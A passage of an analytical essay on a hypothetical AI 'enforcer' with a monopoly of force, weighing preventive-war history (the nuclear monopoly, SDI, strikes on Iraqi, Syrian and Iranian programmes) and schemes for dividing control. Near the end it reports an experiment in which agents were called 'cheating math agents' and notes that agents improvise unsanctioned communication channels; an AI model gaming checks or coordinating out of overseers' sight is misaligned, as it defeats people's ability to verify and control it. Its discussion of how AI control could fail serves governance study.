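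These arrangements rely on the rival being able to respond if the builder stops cooperating. An enforcer that could defeat everyone would remove that ability. The rival would then have to rely on the enforcer's code, or on divided control of the enforcer if the two sides could arrange it. If the code reserved a share for the rival, and the rival could be sure that nobody would change the code, the enforcer would solve the commitment problem it had created. But the rival would need that assurance before the enforcer started running.

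The rival wouldn't need to be completely sure that the builder would keep its word if the offer were generous enough. In the model, the builder could offer a permanent share of up to about 37% before it would do better to let the war happen. If it offered that much, and the rival expected only 5% if the builder broke its word, the rival would wait if it thought there was more than about a one-in-three chance that the builder would honour the offer.

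An equal rival is harder to satisfy. If each side had a 50% chance of winning, war would be worth 8 to each, and the rival would need a guaranteed share of about 37% to match that. The most the builder would offer to avoid war is about 58%, and the rival would accept that only if it thought it had at least a 60% chance of getting it. The United States and China are probably closer to this case than to the one with 30% odds.

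The two governments' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Such a channel could clear up misunderstandings about how advanced each country's projects are. To make an enforcer safe to build, the negotiators would also have to produce a promise that the weaker side could still believe after losing the power to enforce it.

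## What happened when states came close to dominance

Governments have several times watched a rival get close to a large military advantage, and they usually didn't attack first. The closest cases to a bid for dominance are the American monopoly on atomic bombs in the 1940s and the American plan for a missile shield in the 1980s. Rivals' nuclear programmes involved smaller shifts in power, but they provide more cases to compare, and several governments did attack them.

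### The American monopoly on the bomb

Only the United States had atomic bombs between July 1945 and August 1949, and its leaders knew this couldn't last, which gave them the standard motive for preventive war. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let only firm allies have atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before it became a threat (quoted in Malin 2009, *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*). According to Gentile, a military historian, the idea of preventive war became widespread in American planning, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

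Others wanted to give the Soviets an ultimatum. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. *Historical Trends on Preemption* groups Churchill with the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others whose reasoning implied that the West should have stopped Stalin by force, just as it should have stopped Hitler.

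President Truman never tried it, partly because the nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it looked. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and about 30 bombers able to carry them. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that a planned attack with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

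American officials also thought they had more time. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Many officials also thought preventive war was wrong. In 1950 Truman publicly called it "the weapon of dictators", and the Air Force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

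When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it was in a similar position to a country that has built an enforcer and sees a competitor building another. RAND's researchers thought the country in that position was more likely to attack in a race for AGI, but the United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse. This is only mildly reassuring, because fifty unassembled bombs fell far short of a monopoly of force. Truman could not have disarmed the Soviet Union without a third world war, whereas the builder of a working enforcer could disarm its competitor.

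The Soviet Union was the rival that could expect to be dominated, and it didn't attack either. Stalin had no way to reach American bomb factories, but his own programme caught up in four years. A country facing an enforcer would have a reason to act sooner, because the enforcer's code would forbid that country from catching up.

### Russell's forecast

Between 1945 and 1948 Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, as in the Baruch Plan, and threaten war if it refused. At first he seems to have expected the threat to work, so he wasn't asking for a war as some generals were. He later denied having supported such a threat, then admitted it in a 1959 television interview.

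In a 1951 essay Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the 20th century would end with human life extinct, civilisation collapsed after a catastrophic loss of population, or the world under a single government "possessing a monopoly of all the major weapons of war". By 2000 none of these had happened. The third is close to what David Matolcsi now predicts for AI, and readers of his essay asked him why he expected to do better than Russell.

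Matolcsi replied that the forecast was not that bad. He thinks there was about a 50% chance that the century would bring either nuclear war or something like world government, which would make Russell overconfident but also unlucky. In the early 1950s politicians on both sides talked about nuclear war as winnable, and they later stopped. Matolcsi thinks they stopped largely because military technology advanced more slowly than Russell expected, so nobody developed a reliable defence against long-range missiles.

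A commenter objected that economists usually date the slowdown in technology from the 1970s, and that nuclear weapons had become enormously more powerful by then. Russell had also expected war once the Soviet Union had a considerable stock of atomic bombs, whether or not there were further inventions. The commenter thought the peace was better explained by the weapons themselves, which favoured attack over defence, and by agreements to limit defences.

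This second explanation fits the dates better. Technology advanced very quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, but it produced nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so neither side could disarm the other. If that is why Russell was wrong, we can infer little from his mistake about a world with an enforcer, because an enforcer would have to be able to disarm everyone.

### Shields against missiles

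A missile shield that would be nearly useless against a full attack can still help a country that strikes first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them also has 100 perfect interceptors. If its enemy launches everything, 900 warheads get through. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 90% of the enemy's warheads, it can stop all 100 that are left. The enemy may therefore see the shield as preparation for an attack, even if the builder thinks of it as protection.

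Soviet leaders did not accept this reasoning at first. At a summit in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit defences, because he saw weapons that protect people as morally better than weapons that kill them. By 1972 Soviet leaders had changed their minds, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It banned space-based defences and allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site per country.

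The treaty kept both countries vulnerable, which is the opposite of what an enforcer would do. Another advantage was that cheating was slow and easy to see. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The United States complained for years, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. Nobody needed to consider bombing the radar, because it could not have changed the balance of power overnight.

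President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced in March 1983, was much more ambitious. He hoped that new technology, some of it in space, would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused him of trying to disarm the Soviet Union.

Reagan answered this fear by offering to share the technology. He repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev said he couldn't take it seriously, because the United States wouldn't even share milking machines. Reagan may well have meant it, but he had just over two years left in office and couldn't bind his successors. The two men had been discussing whether to abolish all their ballistic missiles, but the talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

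A promise to share did fail for lack of trust, as the case against an enforcer predicts, but the attack it also predicts did not follow. An attack on the United States would have meant nuclear war, and the danger from SDI was distant and doubtful. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least another decade of research to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. Soviet scientists thought that decoys and extra warheads would defeat a shield for much less than it cost to build. Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition of a separate deal on medium-range missiles, which he signed in December 1987.

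Some of this may have been luck. Soviet leaders feared an American first strike in the early 1980s, and historians still argue about how close a NATO exercise in November 1983 came to setting off a war. The dispute over shields continues. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and in 2025 President Trump announced a new shield, the Golden Dome, which China and Russia called destabilising.

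The comparison between SDI and an enforcer works best while the enforcer is half-built and nobody is sure whether it will work, and it fails once the enforcer is running. If SDI had worked, the Soviet Union could still have kept its government and army and continued looking for ways around the shield, but an enforcer would forbid that search.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The most systematic evidence comes from *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), which covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. When the target did not yet have nuclear weapons, states were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two had a history of violent conflict, the target was highly autocratic, or their foreign policies diverged. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor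 worries about international condemnation seemed to deter them.

The history of violent conflict is the clearest of these. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, records that other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The rerun confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the choice of model. The estimate and its standard error imply a 95% range from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size isn't.

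States have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, according to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann). Most of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, January 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, which destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007.

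The list of attacks that governments considered and dropped is more useful for judging what holds them back.

- President Kennedy thought about stopping China from getting the bomb, with options that included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. Officials decided that the military costs were too high, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.
- The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons.
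- India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. Officials feared condemnation abroad, and Fuhrmann thinks the raid would quite possibly have led to war.
- In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's programme. Fear of the cost was one reason it didn't strike, and the two countries then reached a deal that held for some years.

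These stories are hard to reconcile with the finding that retaliation fails to deter, and Fuhrmann acknowledges in a footnote that many of the considerations he describes were insignificant in the statistical analysis. This is likely because the analysis counts states that seriously considered an attack together with states that carried one out. Fear of retaliation can stop leaders from using a plan of attack even if it doesn't stop them from asking for one. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also notes that states have often considered such strikes but rarely carried them out.

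The Rising Powers Initiative reports that a state is more likely to be attacked the closer it gets to having nuclear weapons. Once it has them, the risk falls dramatically, though not below the risk for states that never tried to get them. The risk of attack on an enforcer would probably rise and fall more steeply, with a dangerous period just before the enforcer started working and almost no danger afterwards.

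### Why most expected shifts don't end in war

The commitment-problem model predicts war when a large, fast shift in power is coming, and most versions of it treat the shift as something that just happens, like economic growth. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most such shifts come from military investments, which a government chooses to make. This changes the prediction when everyone can see the investment. The threatened state can promise to attack as soon as the investment starts, so the other state has no reason to start it, and there is no shift and no war.

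If a state can invest in secret and reveal the result only once it is complete, a rival that knows this may attack on inconclusive evidence. Suppose the rival would lose 2 units from a war and 4 from letting the investment succeed. It attacks if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the project exists. If it would lose only 0.5 from a war, a chance above 12.5% is enough. States that would lose less from a war are therefore more likely to attack a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that had ended years earlier.

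Another kind of uncertainty, about future shifts in power, makes war less likely. A government that isn't sure it will be much weaker in ten years has less reason to fight now. Standard models assume that states know how power will shift, but *Peaceful Uncertainty* has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Shifts in power can still cause wars in its model, but less often, so the standard models predict too many.

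The two results suggest that a rival should be calmer if it doubts an enforcer would work, but alarmed if it suspects somebody is secretly building one. Complete openness would remove doubts about secret building, but in Debs and Monteiro's model openness keeps the peace because the state that wanted to invest gives up. If a rival could credibly threaten to attack any enforcer it saw under construction, probably nobody would build one without the rival's consent.

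### Iran since June 2025

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. They also doubted an attack would work, because Iran's programme was spread over many sites, some perhaps secret, and Iran had the skilled people to rebuild it.

By 2025 attacking Iran had become less risky as well as more tempting. Iran and Israel had exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024, and Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, striking enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

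Earlier strikes didn't settle the question of Iran's nuclear program. In August 2026, five months into another US-Israeli campaign, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) described the main sites as badly damaged. But Iran might still have had enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to ten bombs, if it processed the uranium further.

Outsiders also know less than they did before the first strike. In June 2026 the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had no information about the stockpile. Days later, Murphy's *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (2026) reported that Iran still hadn't told the agency what had happened to the bombed sites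 or the material in them. In September the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to International Business Times' *UN Watchdog Says Iran Is Not Cooperating With Investigation Into Uranium Traces* (2026).

The IAEA said in November that it didn't know exactly where an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The uranium stockpile in question is about 441 kilograms. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that Trump had ruled out the need for a deal and that Iranian officials refused to send the uranium abroad.

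Fuhrmann and Kreps were too optimistic about whether anyone would attack Iran, but their doubts about the results have held up fairly well. Something similar happened after Israel attacked Iraq's reactor in 1981. Malin quotes Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, who said "Until Israel's attack, we were only dabbling". Khadduri said Iraq then poured resources into its programme for ten years. He had a motive to blame Israel, but the Belfer Center also warns that strikes can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. An AI project would be at least as easy to hide after an attack, because a copy of a model is much easier to move than 441 kilograms of uranium.

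### How an enforcer compares

The ratings below are rough judgements about how each case looked to the possible attacker.

| Possible attacker and target | Expected shift in power | Certainty about it | Cost of attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | Large | High, but the date was unknown | A war for Europe | No attack |
| Soviet Union, SDI, 1983–87 | Potentially very large | Low | Nuclear war | No attack |
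| United States, Chinese bomb, early 1960s | Moderate | High | Possible major war | No attack |
| India, Pakistani bomb, 1980s | Large | Fairly high | Probable war | Approved, then cancelled |
| United States, North Korean bomb, 1994 | Moderate | Disputed | War in Korea | Temporary deal |
| Israel, Iraqi reactor, 1981 | Large | Disputed | Low | Attack |
| Israel, Syrian reactor, 2007 | Large | Fairly high | Low | Attack |
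| Israel and United States, Iran, 2025 | Large | Disputed | Moderate and falling | Attack |

The difficulty and danger of an attack are a much better guide to which countries were attacked than the size of the shift in power or its certainty, neither of which separates the attacks from the other cases. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, and neither could hit back very hard. Israel also didn't publicly admit to the Syrian raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria to do nothing. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Certainty doesn't fit the pattern because Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor even though France had supplied it for peaceful purposes and the IAEA was inspecting it, while the United States left China alone when it was fairly sure that China would soon have the bomb.

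An enforcer would shift power more than anything in the table, because it could end a country's ability to compete at all. The Soviet bomb ended only an American advantage. Outsiders would probably be unsure that a country was building an enforcer until late in the project, because they would struggle to tell what its data centres were for.

The risk of attacking depends on the method. The states likely to build an enforcer are nuclear powers with many data centres, so bombing them would be much more like attacking the Soviet Union than attacking Syria. Sabotage could be far less risky. Around 2010 a computer worm, almost certainly the work of the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's enrichment centrifuges without starting a war. Judging by past cases, a rival that wanted to stop an enforcer would probably try sabotage first and might never go further. But in none of those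 cases were the reason to attack and the risk of attacking both as great as they would be here.

The historical record also contains very few cases. Three times a state could have attacked to keep or prevent something like dominance and didn't: the United States during its nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union during the same years, and the Soviet Union again over SDI. Even if these cases were independent and closely resembled the prospect of an enforcer, three peaceful outcomes out of three would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of war as high as 63% each time. They aren't independent, since they involve the same two countries and the same kind of weapon.

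Nobody in these cases faced permanent defeat, either. Stalin expected to build his own bomb, and Gorbachev could always have ordered more missiles. Kennedy's successors lived with a nuclear-armed China but kept an arsenal far larger than China's. In the model of preventive war, a rival tolerates several periods of domination if it expects to recover, and attacks if it doesn't. Only the first half of that prediction has been tested historically.

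## Whether the power can be divided or limited

A rival may tolerate being dominated for a while if it expects to recover, so an enforcer would be less frightening if other people could still stop it. But whatever lets them stop a misused enforcer may also let rule-breakers stop a well-used one. A government that can shut the system down when the system starts arresting dissidents can also shut it down before invading another country.

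Stone has raised an extreme version of this, a back door that would let someone trigger a galaxy-wide catastrophe if the enforcer failed to prevent astronomical suffering. People whose machine rulers tortured them might be grateful for it. But Stone thinks that anyone who deliberately destroys a galaxy will most likely do it to end suffering, and such a person would try to find and use this back door.

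### Five trustees

Suppose five trustees control an enforcer, which uses force only when enough of them approve. Each year, each trustee has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of blocking a proper order out of fear, bribery or a mistake. The enforcer is misused if enough corrupt trustees approve an improper order, and paralysed if too few trustees will approve a proper one.

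| Approvals needed | Misuse in a year | Paralysis in a year | Misuse within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% | practically certain |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% | 99.98% |
| 3 | 0.856% | 0.856% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.1% |

If three of the five must agree, misuse and paralysis each have about a 0.9% chance per year. Over 100 independent years, misuse is more likely than not to happen at least once. Requiring all five to agree nearly eliminates misuse, but the enforcer would then be unable to act for about 41 of those years, and somebody might need only one of them to build a superweapon.

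More trustees would help with both problems. With 15 trustees and a rule that eight must agree, the chances of misuse and paralysis each fall to about 0.003% a year, or 0.3% over a century. So the trade-off is severe only when trustees are few or don't fail independently. But both are likely. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and some of those would follow a stronger ally. If there is also a 1% chance each year that something corrupts every trustee at once, such as a back door in the equipment they all use to send their approvals, the chance of misuse within a century is at least 63%, however many trustees there are and even if they must be unanimous.

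### Kant's fear and Deudney's alternative

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that separate states, even at risk of war with each other, were better than one power that outgrew the rest and became a universal monarchy. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal state would turn into a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He hoped for a league of free states that kept the peace without ruling its members.

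Kant's reasoning about distance doesn't hold for machines. An enforcer with a copy in every city, or every star system, would be as strong at the edge of its territory as in the middle. A universal state would then no longer fall apart for the reason Kant gave, which makes the despotism worse than the one he imagined, since he expected that one to end.

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney looks for a middle way between having no common power and having a master, which he calls "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another. Takashi Inoguchi (2008) explains in a review of the book that, for Deudney, security depends on restraints on violence. Some restraints are material, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons. As technology removes these, people have to build political restraints over a larger area. Deudney thinks this area has been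 the whole world since the arrival of nuclear weapons. He concludes that security now needs a mutually restraining world government, and that political liberty can't survive without new kinds of global union.

*The Philadelphian system* uses the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as its historical example. The Union had to deal with both war between the states and despotism at home. In 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers and the states had their own militias, so the federal government could not easily have conquered them. The states also didn't arm against one another as European countries did.

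The Union then broke down in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Seventy-four years is respectable for an arrangement between armed governments, but it falls far short of the permanence an enforcer's builders want. The example also shares a difficulty with the trustees, because the states' ability to resist Washington protected slavery as well as their liberties.

Inoguchi admires Deudney's theory but finds the route to world government unclear. He asks how anybody could get there without too much violence or too rigid a hierarchy, the two things the theory is supposed to avoid, and what would persuade nuclear powers to give up their weapons. He also objects that Deudney reconstructs a single Western tradition and neglects similar ideas elsewhere. This objection matters in practice if China has to accept the resulting government.

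Deudney's standard is hard for an enforcer to meet. For the members to restrain it, enough of them acting together must be able to defeat it, which means it no longer has a monopoly of force. Each way of dividing the power removes some of what was supposed to make an enforcer effective, and some ways offer more in return than others.

### Alarms without weapons

Jacob Watts, whom Stone quotes, would disarm the monitoring machines. They would only raise an alarm, leaving any fighting to people. Watts also suggests matching the amount of monitoring to the danger. A world of peasant farmers would need hardly any, while someone running a laboratory that can quickly build almost anything would need a great deal. Stone thinks this sounds practical with very sophisticated technology, and that the monitors could flag a dangerous project long before anyone started building the equipment.

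This greatly reduces the danger of misuse. Corrupt operators could spy on people or raise a false alarm against an enemy, but they couldn't arrest or kill anyone without persuading somebody else to do it. Agreement should be easier too, since nobody has to disarm before finding out whether the system can be trusted. Rivals would still argue about what the monitors may look at, but they have the same argument in ordinary arms control and sometimes settle it.

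Whether an alarm prevents anything depends on how quickly help arrives. On Earth that could be hours. In space, Stone asked whether somebody could trigger vacuum decay before the alert went out and a response came back, and thought the idea would work if star systems could communicate almost instantly, for instance through wormholes. Without wormholes, an alarm would take 4.2 years to travel between the Sun and its nearest star, and a fleet that left immediately at half the speed of light would arrive about 13 years after the monitors first noticed something. That is soon enough to stop a construction project that takes 50 years, but not one that takes five.

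The neighbours might also decide not to intervene. Forethought points out that punishing an aggressor would be difficult and take a lot of resources, that no one in particular would be responsible for it, and that those in nearby galaxies would rather stay out of it and strengthen their own defences. If defence has the advantage in space, those who did intervene might not be able to break through, and the colony building the bomb would be as safe as its peaceful neighbours.

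Alarms change the danger of preventive war more than they remove it. No government would be about to gain an unbeatable machine, so rivals would lose their main reason for a desperate attack. But each alarm could prompt a smaller attack, and Stone acknowledges that alert systems carry a risk of conflict. If the monitors in each of 1,000 star systems had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of raising a false alarm, there would be an average of one false alarm a year. Neighbours could investigate first and risk arriving too late, or attack at once and sometimes destroy an innocent colony.

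### Neighbours who contain one another

Another option is to keep everybody too weak to cause a disaster. Stone suggests working out the smallest amount of resources that would let a civilisation destroy the galaxy, and forbidding anyone to own that much. The limit might be one star system or a million.

In Stone's first version, only a central enforcer is allowed to exceed the limit. It could easily defeat anyone who broke the rule, and might spend its resources on good works in the meantime. But it would have to spread its forces widely enough to respond quickly while keeping them concentrated enough to win. It would also have to supervise communications and draw borders, which Stone thinks is in deep tension with free will. A council might oversee it, but Stone still worries that it could become corrupt, drift from its original values, or start a catastrophe itself.

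The second version has no enforcer, so nobody needs to trust a single machine. If one civilisation exceeds the limit, several of its neighbours join forces to contain it. They would also have a selfish reason to do so, since a neighbour that keeps growing might eventually dominate them. This is close to Deudney's mutual restraint.

Stone objects that civilisations could combine to break the rule as easily as to uphold it. A few might decide the limit was foolish and pool their resources. With billions of civilisations, this would probably happen often. Others might merge for innocent cultural reasons and exceed the limit that way.

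The police force may itself be a forbidden coalition. Suppose the dangerous experiment takes the energy of 100 stars, nobody may own more than ten, and attackers need three times the defender's resources to win. If a violator has 40 stars by the time its neighbours act, they need 120, so at least 12 civilisations have to pool everything they own, which is enough to run the experiment. If they act when the violator has only 12 stars, they need 36, and four civilisations are enough. So containment is much safer early, when the evidence of bad intentions is weakest and the violator may have an innocent explanation.

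Coalitions can be slow to succeed even when the threat is obvious. European powers needed seven coalitions and more than 20 years to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France for good, partly because France could beat the members or make peace with them one at a time. Europe survived that terrible delay, but a galaxy facing vacuum decay would not get that many attempts.

A resource limit also works only against dangers that need enormous resources. Stone says it wouldn't stop self-replicating spacecraft, or an idea so harmful that spreading it could bring down a civilisation. It might not even stop vacuum decay. The accelerator in *Destroying the universe* would be roughly ten million kilometres long, which would fit inside Mercury's orbit. The later steps might need far more energy, but if they don't, limiting each civilisation to one star system wouldn't prevent vacuum decay.

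Common rules could make coalitions of rule-breakers less likely. In the discussion of Stone's earlier post, Toby Ord wrote that he had long expected humanity to bind its settlements to a common constitution forbidding hostile acts, weapons that could be used for them, and improper seizures of territory. He thought this might solve enough of the coordination problem. Such a constitution would still leave the risk of accidents, which grows with the number of settlements.

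One commenter, Sharmake, suggested that distant civilisations could cooperate through *acausal trade*. Two parties who can predict each other's behaviour might both keep to a bargain without communicating, because each knows that the other's behaviour depends on the same kind of reasoning. If this worked, the speed of light would matter much less. Stone was interested but didn't want to rely on it for long-term survival. It also seems least likely to work on the people it most needs to stop, because those who want to destroy everything have little reason to bargain.

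Containment by neighbours reduces the danger that one person or group will misuse the system, although a strong coalition could still invent a violation and divide up the victim's stars. The neighbours also have to agree again every time somebody grows too large, and each time they might fail. Containment also makes preventive war official policy, so a civilisation about to cross the limit might attack its neighbours first because it knows they would attack once it did.

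### Off switches in many hands

On Earth, where help is near and the parties can watch one another closely, dividing control is more promising. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that humanity should make a large change of course to become safer, but that no single person, institution or AI system should bring about the whole change. Its example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices disables dangerous equipment with electromagnetic pulses. Many actors could build this system together, but if all the devices obey the same instructions, whoever writes those instructions still controls an enforcer.

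The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, proposed in 2026, also spreads out control. It adds an international body to MAIM, the standoff in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The body is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put six countries' coal and steel industries under a joint authority in 1952. The strategy would divide the power to stop dangerous AI work as follows.

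1. The body gathers most of the world's advanced chips at a few closely monitored sites and runs nearly all leading AI research there. It may use the best AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences.
2. If a member breaks the rules, the body can cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to ordinary computing. Harsher penalties need more votes.
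3. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, can switch off chips remotely. A large enough minority can also impose a pause on AI development, even if the body itself wants to continue.
4. As a last resort, a state with the means to do so can bomb the sites without asking anyone. They would be in remote places so that few people died.

The 30% rule makes it very hard to protect a dangerous project. With 20 members, any six could switch it off, so its supporters would have to keep at least 15 from acting. Even if they had a 50% chance of winning over each member, they would succeed only about 2% of the time. But the rule also makes unjustified shutdowns more likely. If each member independently had a 10% chance per year of wanting one, the chance that at least six would want one in a given year would be 1.1%. Countries tend to vote with their allies, however, so a great power with five loyal allies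 could shut down any project it liked.

That may be acceptable for AI research, where a mistaken pause wastes money and time but the members can restart the work. A low threshold for stopping suits a system that is safest when off. An enforcer is not, because pausing it leaves nobody keeping the peace. If the policing ran on the same chips, a government planning an invasion would need only five allies and a good pretext to stop it.

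The right to bomb the sites is the strategy's best protection against misuse. It works even if somebody has captured the international body, since it doesn't rely on that body's votes or machines. It also keeps the body from being unbeatable, which satisfies Deudney's standard. But this protection could weaken, because the body's AI may develop military technologies that favour the defender, and a shield good enough to protect cities from missiles could also protect data centres. The strategy's author expects that a state would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. If that is right, the protection might last for years, but protection against a permanent enforcer would have to last indefinitely.

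Friedman criticises a similar feature of the *AI 2040* deal, the data centres that each side deliberately leaves exposed to the other. He argues that they could tempt somebody to strike first, seize them, or destroy them during a false alarm. Missiles on submarines give their owner time to find out what is happening, but the owner of an exposed data centre may feel that it has to use the data centre before losing it.

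Hidden computers are another weak point. According to the strategy's own figures, AI developers get about ten times as much from the same chips each year. If 1% of the world's chips stayed outside the system and their owners kept up that pace, those chips could do after two years what all the world's chips could do at the start. The owners would probably fall behind while the official project kept advancing, but they would catch up during a long pause.

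The strategy relies on pressure to get countries to join. France, Britain and other willing states would declare that AI development beyond certain thresholds, outside a cooperative framework, threatens their survival. They would describe escalating responses, from market restrictions through cyberattacks and sabotage to missile strikes, but keep the exact thresholds vague. These warnings are meant to alarm foreign publics and officials enough to bring about cooperation before anyone acts on them.

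The strategy could work if it persuaded Washington and Beijing that neither could win a race, but the comparisons used to support it are weak. The Coal and Steel Community went from a public proposal to working institutions in a little over two years, but its members were six countries under American protection, and one, West Germany, was still under Allied occupation. The strategy's author also cites Ukrainian strikes inside Russia as evidence that hitting data centres need not provoke a nuclear response. Russia had invaded Ukraine, so those strikes are weak evidence of how the United States would react if a nuclear-armed ally bombed it in peacetime. The author is openly unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

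The strategy does a lot to prevent misuse, at least while the members' weapons still work. Letting states keep the means to resist makes agreement easier, but the United States would have to give up its lead in computing and accept shares that better reflect population, which makes agreement harder. The strategy also increases the danger of preventive war, because it relies on the threat of one to get governments to join and on the possibility of one to deter the body from misusing its power afterwards.

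### Many machines that check one another

Matolcsi would divide the power within the enforcer among many AI instances of roughly human ability. He doesn't specify the checks and balances, but one group could watch for violations, a second could judge them, a third could control the weapons, and a fourth could audit the rest. Anyone who wanted to misuse the enforcer would then have to corrupt several groups.

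Checks on power work among people partly because plotters need recruits. An AI could copy itself, share memories between the copies and operate many machines at once, so a faction of AIs might grow without persuading anybody. If all the instances are copies of one model, a vote among a thousand of them is much like one trustee voting a thousand times.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems, some simple and others unsolved. The researchers gave the agents a public bulletin board for sharing findings, and told each one that its proofs had to be genuine and that any attempt to get round the checks would earn no credit. Clark's headline calls them "cheating math agents". Clark also mentions that agents given no proper way to communicate tend to improvise one, using things like message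 boards. Cheating on mathematics is very different from seizing power, but the designers of an enforcer couldn't assume that its instances would stay independent just because the plan called for it.

Having different countries train the instances would make a shared flaw less likely. Suppose the United States and China each trained half, and both halves had to approve any use of force. Neither government could then misuse the enforcer alone. But if each half were secretly loyal to its makers, neither would approve force against its own country. Each country would then have the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish, and could break the code safely. A third country could train a third group, with a rule that any two groups could authorise force. The accused country could no longer block action by itself, but any two countries could jointly use the enforcer against the third.

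Aviel Parrack, commenting on Stone's earlier post, proposes to deal with ambition by separating force from everything else people want. Machines called "servant angels" would hold all the decisive weapons but be allowed to do very little. People would enjoy nearly unlimited wealth and freedom, especially in virtual worlds, but could not acquire such weapons. They could amend these rules as their cultures changed. The arrangement might remove much of the temptation to seize control, since ruling the world would bring few extra comforts. It wouldn't deter someone who wanted to impose a religion or avenge an old grievance. Such a person would probably start by trying to exploit the amendment procedure.

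Shared control of the instances makes agreement somewhat easier, because each great power would have its own people and machines inside the system. It also gives those powers less reason to attack before the enforcer is finished. A nuclear power left outside would be as frightened as before, perhaps more so, because its rivals would be working together. How much the checks reduce misuse depends almost entirely on whether the groups are independent, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

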